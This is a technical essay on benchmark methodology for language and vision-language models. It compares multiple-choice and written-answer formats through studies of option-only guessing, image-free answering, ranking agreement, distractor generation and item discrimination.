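Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options with the question than when they had to write an answer. The gap was even larger for reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Nearly every model also scored higher than guessing would predict.

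Some of this gap may come from the grading, because the fixed program that checked the written answers may have rejected correct ones. The researchers reduced this risk by keeping only questions whose reference answers the program could read. They also checked whether models had worked out a slightly wrong answer and picked the nearest option. Picking the nearest option explained only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them.

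Whether models reasoned before or after seeing the options mattered more. When they reasoned before seeing the options and then replied with a single letter, their multiple-choice scores were a good guide to their written scores. When they could reason with the options in view, large models scored much higher on multiple choice than in writing. In a mathematics problem, for example, a model can substitute each option into the equation to see which one works, which takes a different skill from solving it. A multimodal model could likewise search a photograph for the markings of each listed airline, although the experiment did not test this.

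For a stricter comparison, Raman and colleagues gave each model credit for every question it got right either in writing or in the two-step version, which made up for any trouble matching answers to options. They then subtracted the model's advantage from seeing the options alone. All but one of the models in this test still scored higher on multiple choice. If anything, the subtraction is too large, because a model could have solved some of the questions it can answer from the options alone without relying on them.

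This comparison was not possible for most reasoning models, because they can't reply with a single letter without reasoning again with the options in view. The exceptions were the Qwen3 models, whose reasoning can be switched off. They had a larger excess than any of the ordinary models.

It would be a mistake to rank models by their excess, because it has a ceiling of

$$(1-a)\cdot\frac{k-1}{k}.$$

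OpenAI's o3 scored 77.34% on written answers, so with four options its excess could not be more than 17 points. A model that scores 40% on written answers could have an excess of up to 45 points. This partly explains why three reasoning models with fewer than 14 billion parameters had the largest excess. Nearly all the reasoning models scored above 90% with options, so those with lower written scores had a larger excess.

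The 2026 version of the study, *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*, adds a warning for evaluators who use distractors to diagnose errors: the wrong option a model picks is often a misleading guide to the mistake it made. If a model picks KLM for the Air France jet, it may have mistaken the jet for a British Airways one, not a KLM one, and then chosen whatever seemed closest because British Airways wasn't an option.

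### Options without a question

Showing a model only the options tests how much they reveal about the right answer. Most of the models tested by Raman and colleagues beat random guessing in this condition, and every reasoning model beat every non-reasoning one. Qwen3-32B did best, at 13 points above chance. When "none of the above" could replace the right answer, the reasoning models' average lead over the others fell from 12.6 to 5.3 points. The reasoning models chose that option 56% of the time, although it was right only 25% of the time. In their written reasoning, they often treated the item as a trick question.

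Balepur and colleagues found similar success with 12 models on three text benchmarks. GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions, without seeing the questions. Letting models reason before answering significantly improved their scores in only 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark, and longer reasoning barely helped further.

The researchers also read 180 of the models' written explanations. In some, the model relied on shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it looked like the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false statements, or inferred the missing question. On ARC, when a model guessed the question, its guess matched the original in 83% of cases where it chose the right option and 9% where it chose a wrong one. Part of a high score from options alone can therefore come from the knowledge the test is meant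 to measure, so such a score is not always a sign of a bad test. However, a model's explanation may not reflect how it chose, and Balepur and colleagues could not rule out that some models had seen the benchmarks in training.

Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone, which left little role for reasoning. If a benchmark had no training data, they trained the model on half the test questions and tested it on the other half. The benchmarks have different numbers of options, $k$, so the last column makes scores comparable by rescaling each accuracy $A$ to $(kA-1)/(k-1)$, which is 0% for guessing and 100% for a perfect score.

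| Benchmark | Options | Accuracy from options alone | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4 | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro | 10 | 51% | 46% |

MMLU-Pro was designed to be harder than MMLU and includes additional distractors written by GPT-4 Turbo. The trained model does better from the options alone on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU. Raman and colleagues mostly found the reverse with models that were not trained for the task. On the same rescaled measure, nearly all of these models did worse on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, though they still beat guessing by 5 to 10%. Two Mistral models did better on MMLU-Pro.

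The results are compatible if distractors written by a language model have a recognisable style. A model can learn this style by training on hundreds of examples, but without that training it has to rely on what it already knows. Qwen3-4B got only 23% on MMLU-Pro without the training. Harder distractors can therefore remove the obvious clues but introduce new ones, which matter most for models trained on similar questions.

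Some of the 51% on MMMU-Pro might come from memorized answers rather than from clues in the options. The benchmark contains each question twice, once as text with an image and once as a screenshot, and Chandak and colleagues pooled the two versions. If their random split put one copy in the training half and the other in the test half, the model could have memorized the answer.

Even so, only multiple-choice questions can give away clues like these, because written-answer questions have no options. The Chandak team also point out that a model that can use such clues won't necessarily do so when it is given the question too.

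### Answers without the image

A model can also do well without the image if it still has the question. In *HumanVQA* (2026), GPT-6-Luna scored 88.4% with the image and 54.3% with only the question and options. Across all the models in that test, accuracy was 57–94% with the image and 49–60% without it. *MMGist* (2026) reports scores of 51.2% on MMMU and 66.7% on AI2D without images. The AI2D score is 26 points higher than the DatBench models' average when they saw the diagrams but had to write their answers. The two studies used different models, but the comparison suggests that on AI2D the options may help more than the diagrams.

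The options are only one cause of this success. In *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) mention a question about the colour of a sidewalk, whose wording and options strongly favour "gray" even without the photograph. A model given no options would probably write "gray" too.

The DatBench results confirm that written answers have the same problem. All 27 models answered the questions from 33 datasets without the images. In VQAv2, where models write their answers, at least one of them solved more than 70% of the questions. *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations* gives examples of how this can happen. A model can answer "white" to a question about the colour of a toilet because most toilets are white. It can use general knowledge instead of the diagram to answer that a mosquito develops in four stages. It can also count how often the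 digit 2 appears in the numbers from 1 to 30 from the question alone.

The 70%, however, overstates how well a typical model would do without the image, because it pools the results of 27 models. For written answers, DatBench discards a question if even one of them gets it right without the image. Many VQAv2 questions call for yes or no, and if 27 models guess independently, at least one will almost certainly be right.

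*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) used a smaller group of five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Without the image, at least one of them answered 2,190 of 4,751 questions (46%) correctly. About half of the questions were multiple-choice, and the rest required yes or no or another written answer. With any one model left out, the share was between 38% and 46%. GPT-5.5 contributed little because 79% of its replies without the image were empty.

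The difference between a model's scores with and without the image is more informative. In the DatBench paper, the average difference was 60.2 points for counting objects, 42.3 for locating them, 14.9 for spatial reasoning and 13.0 for mathematics. The paper concludes that models rely heavily on text in both mathematics and spatial reasoning, but this is doubtful for spatial reasoning. Most of the models scored below 25% on those questions even with the image, so a loss of 14.9 points may be most of their score. A small difference can mean either that a model didn't need the image or that it couldn't use it.

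A model that answers correctly without the image may still use the image when it has one. Asked the color of a toilet, it might answer "white" from the question alone but give a different answer when the photograph shows a blue one. If the toilet is white, the item can't distinguish a model that uses the image from one that doesn't, with or without answer options.

Better questions can make it harder for models to answer without the image. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) tested six open models on questions designed to depend on the image. On the easiest version, the models scored 40–69% with the image and 5–9% without it.

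## Whether choosing and writing test the same ability

A model that does better with options than without them may still be using a single ability. On this view, choosing and writing measure the same thing, and choosing is simply easier. If $\theta_i$ is the ability of model $i$, its score in format $f$ is

$$x_{i,f}=\alpha_f+\beta_f\,\theta_i+e_{i,f},\qquad \beta_f>0,$$

where $\alpha_f$ and $\beta_f$ depend only on the format and $e_{i,f}$ is random error. Blind guessing fits this formula, since its effect on a score is linear: it raises every score below 100% but leaves the models in the same order.

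If choosing and writing test the same ability, both formats should rank models the same way apart from random error, and a model that can answer a question in writing should rarely get it wrong when given options. Chandak and colleagues found such failures in mathematics, but they were a small minority of the disagreements between formats. A large gap between scores in the two formats is not evidence against the claim if every model has a similar gap, but a gap that varies enough between models to change their ranking would cast doubt on it.

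### Evidence from tests of people

Education researchers have long compared the two formats on people. *On the equivalence of constructed-response and multiple-choice tests* (1977) tested a hypothesis much like the formula above, that tests with the same content measure the same attribute and differ only in scale and error. The researchers gave 199 eighth-grade students 12 tests of mathematical reasoning and verbal comprehension in three formats: written answers, ordinary multiple choice, and Coombs multiple choice, in which students cross out the options they believe are wrong. The hypothesis held for mathematical reasoning, but there was some evidence against it for verbal comprehension.

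Schult and Sparfeldt (2016) used much larger samples from PIRLS and TIMSS, two international school tests. Scores in both formats correlated at about 0.5 with students' grades, and the correlations differed by 0.01 for reading and 0.02 for mathematics. They conclude that the format makes little difference to validity. But the questions in the two formats were different, and two tests can predict grades equally well while measuring partly different abilities.

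These results are only a rough guide to models. A student who knows that the answer is B can mark B regardless of the punctuation around it, but some models can't. Developers can also train a model heavily on one format. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on multiple-choice questions, its multiple-choice score rose and its written score fell, so the two scores can't both measure the same single ability.

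### How far the rankings agree

To calculate Kendall's tau, the evaluator checks for each pair of models whether the same model is ahead in both formats. If $C$ pairs agree and $D$ disagree, then for $n$ models without ties

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Rosenthal and colleagues tested seven models, which form 21 pairs. They report τ values of 0.67 on V\*Bench, 0.52 on HRBench-4K (another set of high-resolution images) and 0.09 on A-OKVQA. Recalculating these from the published average scores gives 0.71, 0.52 and 0.05. On HRBench-4K, 16 pairs of models rank in the same order in both formats and five rank in opposite orders.

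The table shows the average scores on the two datasets where the rankings agreed least and most.

| Model | A-OKVQA, options | A-OKVQA, written | V\*Bench, options | V\*Bench, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.8% | 30.3% | 77.3% | 65.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 82.0% | 42.0% | 69.6% | 66.0% |
| LLaVA-OV-7B | 81.3% | 33.5% | 62.4% | 61.5% |
| Phi-4 | 80.5% | 51.2% | 69.8% | 63.1% |
| Phi-3.5 | 79.4% | 34.5% | 47.5% | 46.9% |
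| Gemma-3-4B | 78.0% | 32.0% | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 67.1% | 33.2% | 31.2% | 39.0% |

On A-OKVQA, Qwen2.5-VL ranked first on multiple choice and last on written answers. Leaving it out raises τ from 0.05 to 0.47. Five of the seven written scores are also within about four points of each other, so small changes in the scoring could reorder them. Seven models are too few to say much about moderate agreement, because two unrelated rankings would have a τ of 0.52 or higher about 7% of the time.

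Layouts in which some models rarely gave a valid label don't explain the disagreement. The multiple-choice scores are averages over all 48 layouts, including these. With only the layouts that use capital letters, τ is 0.62 on V\*Bench, 0.43 on HRBench-4K and 0.14 on A-OKVQA.

The spread in the models' ability probably matters more, because two imperfect measures are more likely to agree about large differences than about small ones. When the models are given options, their scores on V\*Bench range from 31% to 77%, while six of the seven scores on A-OKVQA are within nine points of each other.

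The MMMU results of Liu and colleagues show the same pattern. They tested 14 existing models, from Qwen2.5-VL-3B to GPT-5, on the original questions and on versions rewritten to work without options. Across all 91 pairs of models, τ is 0.71. But among the six models that scored between 65% and 72% with options, only eight of 15 pairs keep their order, so τ is 0.07. Qwen3-VL-8B beat GPT-4.1 mini by 68.5% to 65.3% with options, but lost by 46.5% to 51.6% with written answers. With 900 questions, chance can easily move a score by a point or two, but it probably doesn't explain why the gap between these two models shifted by more than eight points. The two formats therefore usually rank models in the same order when one is much better, but often rank models of similar strength differently.

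### Showing a model its own answer

To separate finding an answer from choosing an option, Rosenthal and colleagues reran the multiple-choice test with each model's written answer in the prompt. If a model just matched that answer to the options, its multiple-choice score should have moved towards its written score.

On A-OKVQA, showing the models their own written answers hardly changed their multiple-choice scores. With capital letters as labels, LLaVA-OV scored 90.6% whether or not it saw its answer, although only 33.5% of its written answers had counted as correct. Qwen2.5-VL scored 87.7% with its answer and 87.6% without it. Either the models ignored what they had written, or many of the rejected answers were close enough to the right option not to mislead them. On V\*Bench, seeing the written answers raised Gemma-3's score from 34.6% to 41.0% and lowered Qwen2.5-VL's from 79.9% to 73.9%.

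Scores also remained sensitive to the layout. With lowercase option labels on A-OKVQA, LLaVA-OV scored between 4% and 91%, depending on the punctuation. Having an answer in the prompt doesn't help a model that fails to write an acceptable label.

Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that multiple choice is a distinct evaluation setting and not a direct measure of how well models answer freely. This is sensible advice for reading scores, but the experiment doesn't show that the two formats require different abilities, because the written test also differed in other ways. Its prompt told models to answer "based solely on the image", although A-OKVQA also tests general knowledge. For A-OKVQA and HRBench-4K, Qwen2.5-32B rewrote each correct option as a full sentence, which became the reference answer. People checked that the sentence meant the same as the option, but a question could still have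 other correct answers. V\*Bench, where the rankings agreed best, already had reference answers for the written format.

Qwen2.5-32B also judged the written answers, and Rosenthal and colleagues say they did not systematically validate it as a judge. It belongs to the same model family as two of the seven models, but one of those two, Qwen2.5-VL, came last on A-OKVQA, which should not have happened if the judge favoured models from its own family.

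### Questions that need their options

The formats can be compared fairly only on questions that can still be answered without their options, which rules out questions like "Which of the following statements is true?" Liu and colleagues used fixed rules and a language model to remove unsuitable questions from MMMU's validation set, then had a language model check that each remaining question had only one correct answer. This left 44.1% of the questions. In a sample that they checked by hand, the filter wrongly kept 2% and wrongly removed 2%.

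They describe four common kinds of unsuitable question. Some refer to the options, some ask for an opinion, and some are unfinished sentences, such as "The letter E in the diagram represents…". The rest have several correct answers, only one of which is among the options.

Some of these questions can still be answered in writing. A model can complete an unfinished sentence, and a question with several correct answers works if the benchmark lists more reference answers. The 44.1% therefore includes only questions that work without changes, and a careful editor could convert some of the others.

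For questions that depend on their options, Liu and colleagues turned each option into a true-or-false statement, which changes the task. A model can choose the best of four options by comparing them, but marking each one true or false also requires a threshold for how plausible a statement must be to count as true. A model could rank the right answer first every time and still fail because it also marks the second-best statement true.

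Models tend to accept too many statements. When Liu and colleagues converted questions from *MMMU-Pro* in this way, GPT-5 accepted more than one statement in 72% of its wrong answers. The figure was 86% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B and 63% for the 7B version. So a lower score after this conversion can come from a poor threshold for accepting statements, even if the model can pick the best option.

Rewriting can also make a question easier. One MMMU item begins "Goya created this work while", and its options include political exile, military service, work as a court painter and study in Rome. The rewritten question asks what professional position Goya held at the time. A model can rule out exile and study from that wording alone, without using the image.

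### How specific the answer should be

A question that makes sense without options can still leave unclear how specific the answer should be. A model shown a beagle could write "dog", "hound" or "beagle", just as it could write "Bird" or "Herring Gull" in the earlier example. Multiple-choice options settle this, and the wrong options determine how much the model has to recognise. It has to know the breed to choose "beagle" over "basset", "bloodhound" and "foxhound", but it only has to see a dog to choose "beagle" over "tractor", "teapot" and "violin".

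Image classification suits this question because the dataset fixes the class names in advance. In *Open-ended VQA benchmarking of Vision-Language models by exploiting Classification datasets*, Ging, Bravo and Brox (2024) turned several classification datasets into written questions. One was ImageNet, whose validation set has 50,000 photographs in 1,000 classes. They cropped each photograph to its largest labelled object and asked "What's this?" or a similar question. The cropping was meant to keep a model from describing a tree when the label was "porcupine".

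A text encoder turned each answer and all 1,000 class names into vectors. An answer counted as correct if the nearest class name was the right one. This way, "a mountain lion" can match "cougar", although the two share no words.

If the nearest class was wrong, the model got a follow-up question. Suppose the label was "Newfoundland dog" and the model had written "A black dog standing in the water". The program searched the categories above "Newfoundland dog" in the hierarchy for the one most similar to the answer, which was "dog". The follow-up question was then "What type of dog is this?" If no category was similar enough, the question was "What type of object is this?", to avoid giving away part of the answer.

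The table shows the results for ImageNet. It also shows how often the first answer matched the class name exactly.

| Model | Nearest class, first question | Nearest class, after follow-up | Exact match, first question |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 (OPT) | 57.1% | 67.2% | 0.9% |
| BLIP-2 (T5) | 54.5% | 64.7% | 1.8% |
| LLaVA | 45.1% | 57.1% | 0.0% |
| InstructBLIP (T5) | 41.1% | 55.4% | 19.6% |
| InstructBLIP (Vicuna) | 39.7% | 55.1% | 19.3% |
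| BLIP | 24.5% | 34.7% | 9.2% |
| X2-VLM large | 23.7% | 33.5% | 8.8% |
| X2-VLM base | 21.2% | 29.2% | 7.8% |

Ging and colleagues report that the follow-up question improved scores by an average of 32% relative to the first score, with an average gain of about 11 points. Some of this gain may come from having a second try. A model that first calls a Newfoundland a Labrador also gets to answer again, even though its first answer was already specific enough. The models are from 2022 and 2023, and newer ones may need less prompting.

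An unclear level of detail lowered the scores of all eight models but did not change their order, much as a harder format should if choosing and writing test the same ability. The scoring rule affected the order much more. The τ between the nearest-class and exact-match rankings is −0.14, although both use the same written answers. Two ways of scoring one format can therefore disagree more than choosing and writing did on A-OKVQA.

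Exam designers face a similar problem when testing people. Cook and Clauser (2015), in *The generated response option item*, proposed a format in which the candidate types an answer and then selects from matching entries in a stored list. Someone who types "guinea" sees Guinea, Guinea-Bissau, Equatorial Guinea and Papua New Guinea. The candidate has to produce part of the answer, and the computer can score the final choice without a judge. The list can still help someone who remembers only part of a name, so Cook and Clauser are too optimistic in presenting the format as free of the limitations of both written answers and multiple choice.

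### One set of photographs, several formats

*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) compared choosing and writing more directly, using newer models and ImageNet photographs. In the multiple-choice test, each model received four class names and replied with a letter. In another test, it received all 1,000 class names and had to reply with one of them. In the written test, it received no list, and a program matched its answer to the nearest class name, as in the study by Ging and colleagues.

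The researchers varied the distractors on 625 photographs, each from a different class. Some distractors were random classes, and some had names similar to that of the correct class. The hardest were classes that a specialised image classifier tends to confuse with the correct one. The last column of the table shows the results of the test with the full list.

| Model | Random | Similar names | Easily confused | All 999 other classes |
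|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.6% | 95.9% | 90.7% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 99.3% | 93.1% | 85.8% | 64.2% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 99.6% | 92.7% | 83.7% | 63.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 99.3% | 88.6% | 79.9% | 42.6% |

With random distractors, all four models are almost perfect and nearly tied. In the other three columns, the models rank in the same order, with larger gaps as the task gets harder. We would expect this pattern if the formats tested one ability at several levels of difficulty. Distractors with similar names are less reliably difficult than visually confusable ones. For example, the classes closest in name to "lens cap" include "swimming cap" and "shower cap", which look little like a lens cap.

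Random distractors can also hide mistakes in the benchmark. Human annotators relabelled the photographs and found that the original label was wrong for 55 of the 625, not counting those that fit none of the classes. GPT-4o still chose the original label for nearly all of these, presumably because it was closer to the photograph than three random classes. For photographs with a single new label that differed from the original, the researchers also offered both labels along with two random ones, and GPT-4o chose the new label about half the time. A model that answers in its own words would probably lose credit on many of these photographs, since it wouldn't see the wrong label among a list of options.

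### What the mapping does to written answers

A larger comparison used 31,250 relabelled photographs. An answer counted as correct if it matched any of the photograph's new labels. The table compares free writing with naming a class from the full list. When a model was given the list but replied with something not on it, the researchers either marked the reply wrong or assigned it to the nearest class name.

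| Model | Written freely | From the list, exact | From the list, nearest | Replies not on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.6% | 81.3% | 82.4% | 5.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 76.7% | 71.4% | 74.4% | 10.5% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 70.6% | 52.8% | 62.8% | 26.8% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 68.2% | 72.4% | 72.6% | 0.9% |

Two of the four models did better without the list. Kisel and colleagues note that earlier studies generally found the opposite, and they attribute this to those studies scoring written answers by searching for the class name. They did not score their own models that way, so the different result may also be partly due to the newer models. But the scoring method can make a difference this large. In the test by Ging and colleagues, 35.5% of the first answers from BLIP-2 (OPT) contained the name of the right class, while 57.1% were closer to that class than to any other.

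The written score also depends on the text encoder and on whether the class names stand alone or in short phrases. Across six combinations of the two, Qwen3-VL's score ranged from 65.7% to 76.7%, according to the supplement to *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*. Five of the six combinations ranked the four models in the same order. For the main results, the researchers chose each model's best encoder using the same photographs they scored it on, which probably makes the written scores slightly too high.

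The written prompt asked for the most specific label possible, such as "golden retriever puppy", and told models to avoid words like "dog". Specific answers are easier to match to ImageNet classes. A program can assign "golden retriever puppy" to the class "golden retriever", but it has no good way to choose among the roughly 120 breeds in ImageNet if the answer is only "dog".

The supplement also compares two ways of choosing from the full list. On the 625 photographs, LLaVA-OneVision scored 42.6% when it replied with a class name and 7.7% when it replied with the class's number. Qwen3-VL fell from 64.2% to 48.0%, and GPT-4o from 74.2% to 70.2%. Both versions required the same visual recognition and offered the same classes, so these losses must come from handling the numbers.

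### What remains of the one-ability claim

A change in ranking shows that choosing and writing test different abilities only if the question stayed the same, the scoring was fair to both formats, and the change is too large to be due to chance. The near-zero τ on A-OKVQA meets none of these conditions convincingly. The written prompt discouraged the use of general knowledge, nobody had systematically validated the judge, and five written scores were almost tied.

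The ImageNet results are better evidence, because free writing and naming a class from the list used the same photographs, labels and mapping. Seeing the list raised GPT-4o's score by 4.8 points and InternVL3.5's by 4.4, but lowered Qwen3-VL's by 2.3 and LLaVA-OneVision's by 7.8. The test used more than 31,000 photographs, so chance can't explain effects this large in opposite directions. InternVL3.5 overtook LLaVA-OneVision when both saw the list, so the strict form of the one-ability claim is false for these models.

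The extra ability need not be visual, however. LLaVA-OneVision almost always picked the right class from four when the distractors were random, and it named many objects without any list, so its trouble seems to be with using a list of 1,000 names. The list may have helped GPT-4o by showing which names ImageNet uses and how specific they are. In that case, part of its gain comes from a clearer question. The rest may come from recognising names it would not have recalled, which is a real difference in ability, but these scores can't separate the two effects.

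## How dependably each format separates models

Even if multiple-choice and written questions tested exactly the same ability, one format could separate models more reliably. Guessing makes real differences between models harder to see in multiple-choice scores, and scoring errors can create false differences between models' scores on written answers.

### What guessing costs

If one model knows 40% of the answers and another knows 45%, their written scores are 5 points apart, assuming the scoring rule makes no mistakes. On multiple-choice questions with four options, if both models guess randomly when they don't know the answer, they score 55% and 58.75%, so the gap shrinks to 3.75 points. With $k$ options, random guessing multiplies any gap by $(k-1)/k$, because the weaker model has more questions left to guess.

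A smaller gap takes more items to detect. Let $d$ be the gap and $q$ the share of items that exactly one of the two models gets right. An evaluator who gives both models the same items, and wants an 80% chance of finding the gap significant at the usual 5% level, needs about

$$n\approx 7.85\cdot\frac{q-d^2}{d^2}$$

items. The answer depends on how far the two models know the same things.

| Overlap in knowledge | Items only one model knows | Items needed, written | Items needed, four options | Ratio |
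|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond chance | 49% | 1,530 | 2,730 | 1.8 |
| Partial | 25% | 780 | 1,980 | 2.5 |
| The better model knows everything the other knows | 5% | 150 | 1,350 | 9.1 |

The usual estimate of 1.8 times as many items is therefore the lowest of these cases. In the last row, the written answers differ on only one item in 20, always in the better model's favour. Guessing adds chance disagreements on about a fifth of all items, which makes the real differences hard to detect. Actual pairs of models probably fall between the extremes, since many of the same questions are hard for most models.

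More options help, and with ten options and no overlap beyond chance, the ratio falls from 1.8 to 1.3. All these figures assume blind guessing. Offering options can also widen the gap between models if the better model is better at ruling out the wrong options.

### What scoring errors cost

Now suppose that two models both answer 85% of the questions correctly in writing, but a string rule rejects 8% of one model's correct answers and 13% of the other's. If $a$ is a model's true accuracy and $\rho$ is the share of its correct answers that the rule rejects, its score is

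$$a(1-\rho).$$

The two models are equally able, but they score 78.2% and 73.95%, a gap of about 4 points. The second model would need a true accuracy of almost 90% to match the first model's score. Such rejection rates are realistic, since the ST-VQA results of Ye and colleagues imply about 8% for InternVL3-8B and 11% for GPT-5.4.

Adding items reduces sampling noise but not this bias. With 500 items and unrelated errors, the standard error of the difference is about 2.7 points, so a careful reader would give little weight to a 4-point lead. With 10,000 items, the standard error falls to 0.6 points, and the same false lead looks conclusive.

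Multiple choice can have a similar bias, because a layout of labels may cause errors for one model and not another. But this bias is easier to notice, since a program can count replies with no valid label, while finding wrongly rejected written answers takes a person or a model judge.

### Turning written questions into multiple choice

The main practical argument for multiple choice is that anyone can repeat the scoring, because once the options are fixed, a program can compare letters the same way years later. After finding that two versions of GPT-4o gave different scores as judges, Zhang and colleagues built AutoConverter to make scoring repeatable without paying people to write the wrong options.

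AutoConverter consists of several copies of GPT-4o with different instructions. Five of them use the image, the question and the right answer to propose distractors, each targeting one source of error: misunderstood concepts, misread images, faulty reasoning, mishandled data or "question bias". A reviewer criticises the proposals, the proposers revise them, and a selector keeps the three hardest. For a question about a right-angled triangle in a circle with a diameter of 17 inches and a radius of 8.5, the system offered 23 (the sum of the two shorter sides), 17 (the diameter) and 9.5 (17 halved incorrectly).

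A distractor can be hard to rule out because it is also correct. Another copy of GPT-4o therefore rates how clearly each question has a single right answer, on a scale from 1 to 5. If the rating is below 4, a refiner rewrites the distractors, for up to three rounds.

An experiment on MMMU shows the tension between making distractors hard and making sure they are wrong. Four small open models averaged 41.8% with the original distractors, 46.0% with distractors from one simple prompt, and 40.7% with AutoConverter's. Without the refiner, the models' average fell to 37.8%, but the average correctness rating also fell, from 4.69 to 4.28. Some of the added difficulty probably came from distractors that were also correct answers, so a low score alone is poor evidence that the options are good.

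Zhang and colleagues then applied the system to up to 500 questions from each of 20 datasets, 12 with written answers and eight already multiple choice. Six doctoral students checked 2,400 of the 9,450 resulting questions, including every one rated below 5. They judged 51% of the lowest-rated questions correct and 95% of a sample of the highest-rated. Removing the faulty ones left the 9,018 questions of the benchmark VMCBench. Nobody checked about 7,050 of the top-rated questions, so if 5% of those are also faulty, about 350 faulty questions remain. Of the errors the students found, 59% were wrong reference answers in the original datasets, which would also distort scores for written answers.

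On the benchmark's test set, 33 models scored from 36.4% to 85.0%. But on questions about reading text in images, the six best models overall scored between 93% and 97%, and Qwen2-VL-7B tied with GPT-4o at 96.4%. These models date from 2024, and stronger ones would have even less room to differ. A model choosing among four strings can often pick the right one without reading every character, so a question converted to multiple choice may separate models that read text well less effectively than the original.

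### Whether a model judge does as well

Zhang and colleagues checked whether conversion preserves the ranking of models. They used GPT-4o to judge written answers and treated the resulting ranking as correct. The table shows how closely two cheaper methods reproduced it, measured by Spearman's rank correlation, which compares each model's positions in two rankings and is 1 if the rankings are identical.

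| Dataset | Converted to multiple choice | Written answers, string rule |
|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 0.85 | 0.09 |
| OKVQA | 0.71 | 0.19 |
| VizWiz | 0.97 | 0.00 |

OKVQA asks general-knowledge questions about photographs, and VizWiz contains questions from blind people about photographs they took. On all three datasets, multiple choice reproduced the judge's ranking far better than string rules did. The prompt's vagueness about length probably explains part of the difference on VQAv2.

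The experiment uses the judge's ranking as the standard of comparison, so it can't show that multiple choice ranks models better than the judge does. Scoring the written answers with the same judge would correlate perfectly with that ranking. An evaluator who trusts the judge enough to use it as the standard could apply it to the written answers and skip the conversion to multiple choice.

A model judge would therefore remove most of multiple choice's advantage in ranking models. Multiple-choice scores would still be easier to reproduce, although a fixed judge with downloadable weights comes close. Such a judge's mistakes may not affect all models equally, however.

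Questions converted to multiple choice also depend on a model, which writes the wrong options. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each write a set of wrong options, then compared how 18 models ranked on the three sets. The rank correlations averaged 0.90. They conclude that the choice of writer introduces no significant bias, but with an average of 0.90, a model could still rank a place or two higher on the set it wrote.

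### Following one model through training

Developers also need to compare saved versions of the same model to decide which to keep. Running a full set of benchmarks on each would take too long, so they use a small validation set as a guide. *Closed-Task Validation*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper by a different team (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues), compared two such guides while training a model on more than five million examples.

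Researchers used AutoConverter to make multiple-choice versions of 2,230 questions from six benchmarks. For the written version, the model generated an answer, and each benchmark's own metric scored it. For the multiple-choice version, they compared the probabilities of the options without having the model generate anything. As training went on, the correlation with the model's results on a separate test of about 39,400 questions was 0.798 for option probabilities and 0.061 for written answers.

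The written score was almost useless as a guide in this run, but the cause could be the scoring more than the format. A model's phrasing can change during training, and under a string rule those changes raise or lower the score. Having a model judge score the written answers would be the natural way to check this, but the experiment did not include that condition.

If many of the final test's questions were multiple-choice, option probabilities would have an advantage, because both scores would rise as the model got better at handling options. *Closed-Task Validation* calls this large test a gold standard, but neither its abstract nor its slides give the test's answer format. The figure of 0.798 is therefore weak evidence about how well option probabilities predict written performance.

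A shared trend can also inflate the correlation, because two scores that both rise steadily over 3,100 training steps will correlate strongly even if neither helps a developer choose between neighbouring versions. Liu and colleagues found that training on multiple-choice questions can lower a model's written score, so a developer who tracks only the multiple-choice score could keep the wrong version.

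### Why a stable ranking is weak evidence

More generally, a high correlation between rankings doesn't show that a test can separate models of similar ability. For example, a test might always place six strong models above six weak ones but order the models within each group at random. It wouldn't help anyone choose between two strong models, yet its ranking would have an average Spearman correlation of 0.76 with the true order, higher than the 0.71 for OKVQA.

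*Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations*, the DatBench paper, makes this argument about smaller versions of benchmarks. Its 27 models differ widely in size and ability, so even a random selection of questions soon reproduces their overall ranking. The paper therefore looks at how well each question separates strong models from weak ones, a property called item discrimination. It measures this with the point-biserial correlation,

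$$r_{pb}=\frac{\bar M_1-\bar M_0}{s}\sqrt{p(1-p)},$$

where $\bar M_1$ is the average overall score of the models that got the item right, $\bar M_0$ is the average for those that got it wrong, $s$ is the standard deviation of all the overall scores, and $p$ is the share of models that got the item right.

If four models have overall scores of 30, 40, 60 and 70, an item that only the top two get right has an $r_{pb}$ of 0.95. The value is 0 if only the models scoring 30 and 70 get it right, and −0.95 if only the bottom two do. Negative values often point to a fault in the item, such as a wrong reference answer or a clue that misleads the better models.

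Guessing lowers these values. If a share $w$ of the models know the answer and the others guess at random among $k$ options, the item's correlation with ability shrinks by a factor of

$$\sqrt{\frac{(k-1)w}{1+(k-1)w}}.$$

Guessing reduces discrimination most on hard questions, which evaluators need to separate the strongest models. With four options, a question keeps 85% of its discrimination when 90% of the models know the answer, 77% when half know it, and 48% when only 10% do.

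DatBench keeps the questions with the highest $r_{pb}$. About 40% of the document questions account for 90% of the total discrimination, the sum of $r_{pb}$ over all questions. The sum over the selected questions peaks when 75% are selected, because many of the rest have negative $r_{pb}$. On general questions, the range of model scores widens from roughly 65–80% on the original benchmarks to 10–65% on the selection. DatBench also reserves up to a fifth of its places for valid questions that none of the 27 models could answer. These questions don't separate the current models but may separate future ones.

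These gains are probably overstated, because the same models were used to choose the questions and to measure the improvement. With 27 models, the $r_{pb}$ of a question that doesn't separate strong models from weak ones still varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.2, so some of the highest values are likely to be partly due to chance. Testing the chosen questions on models that weren't used to choose them would show how much of the improvement is real.

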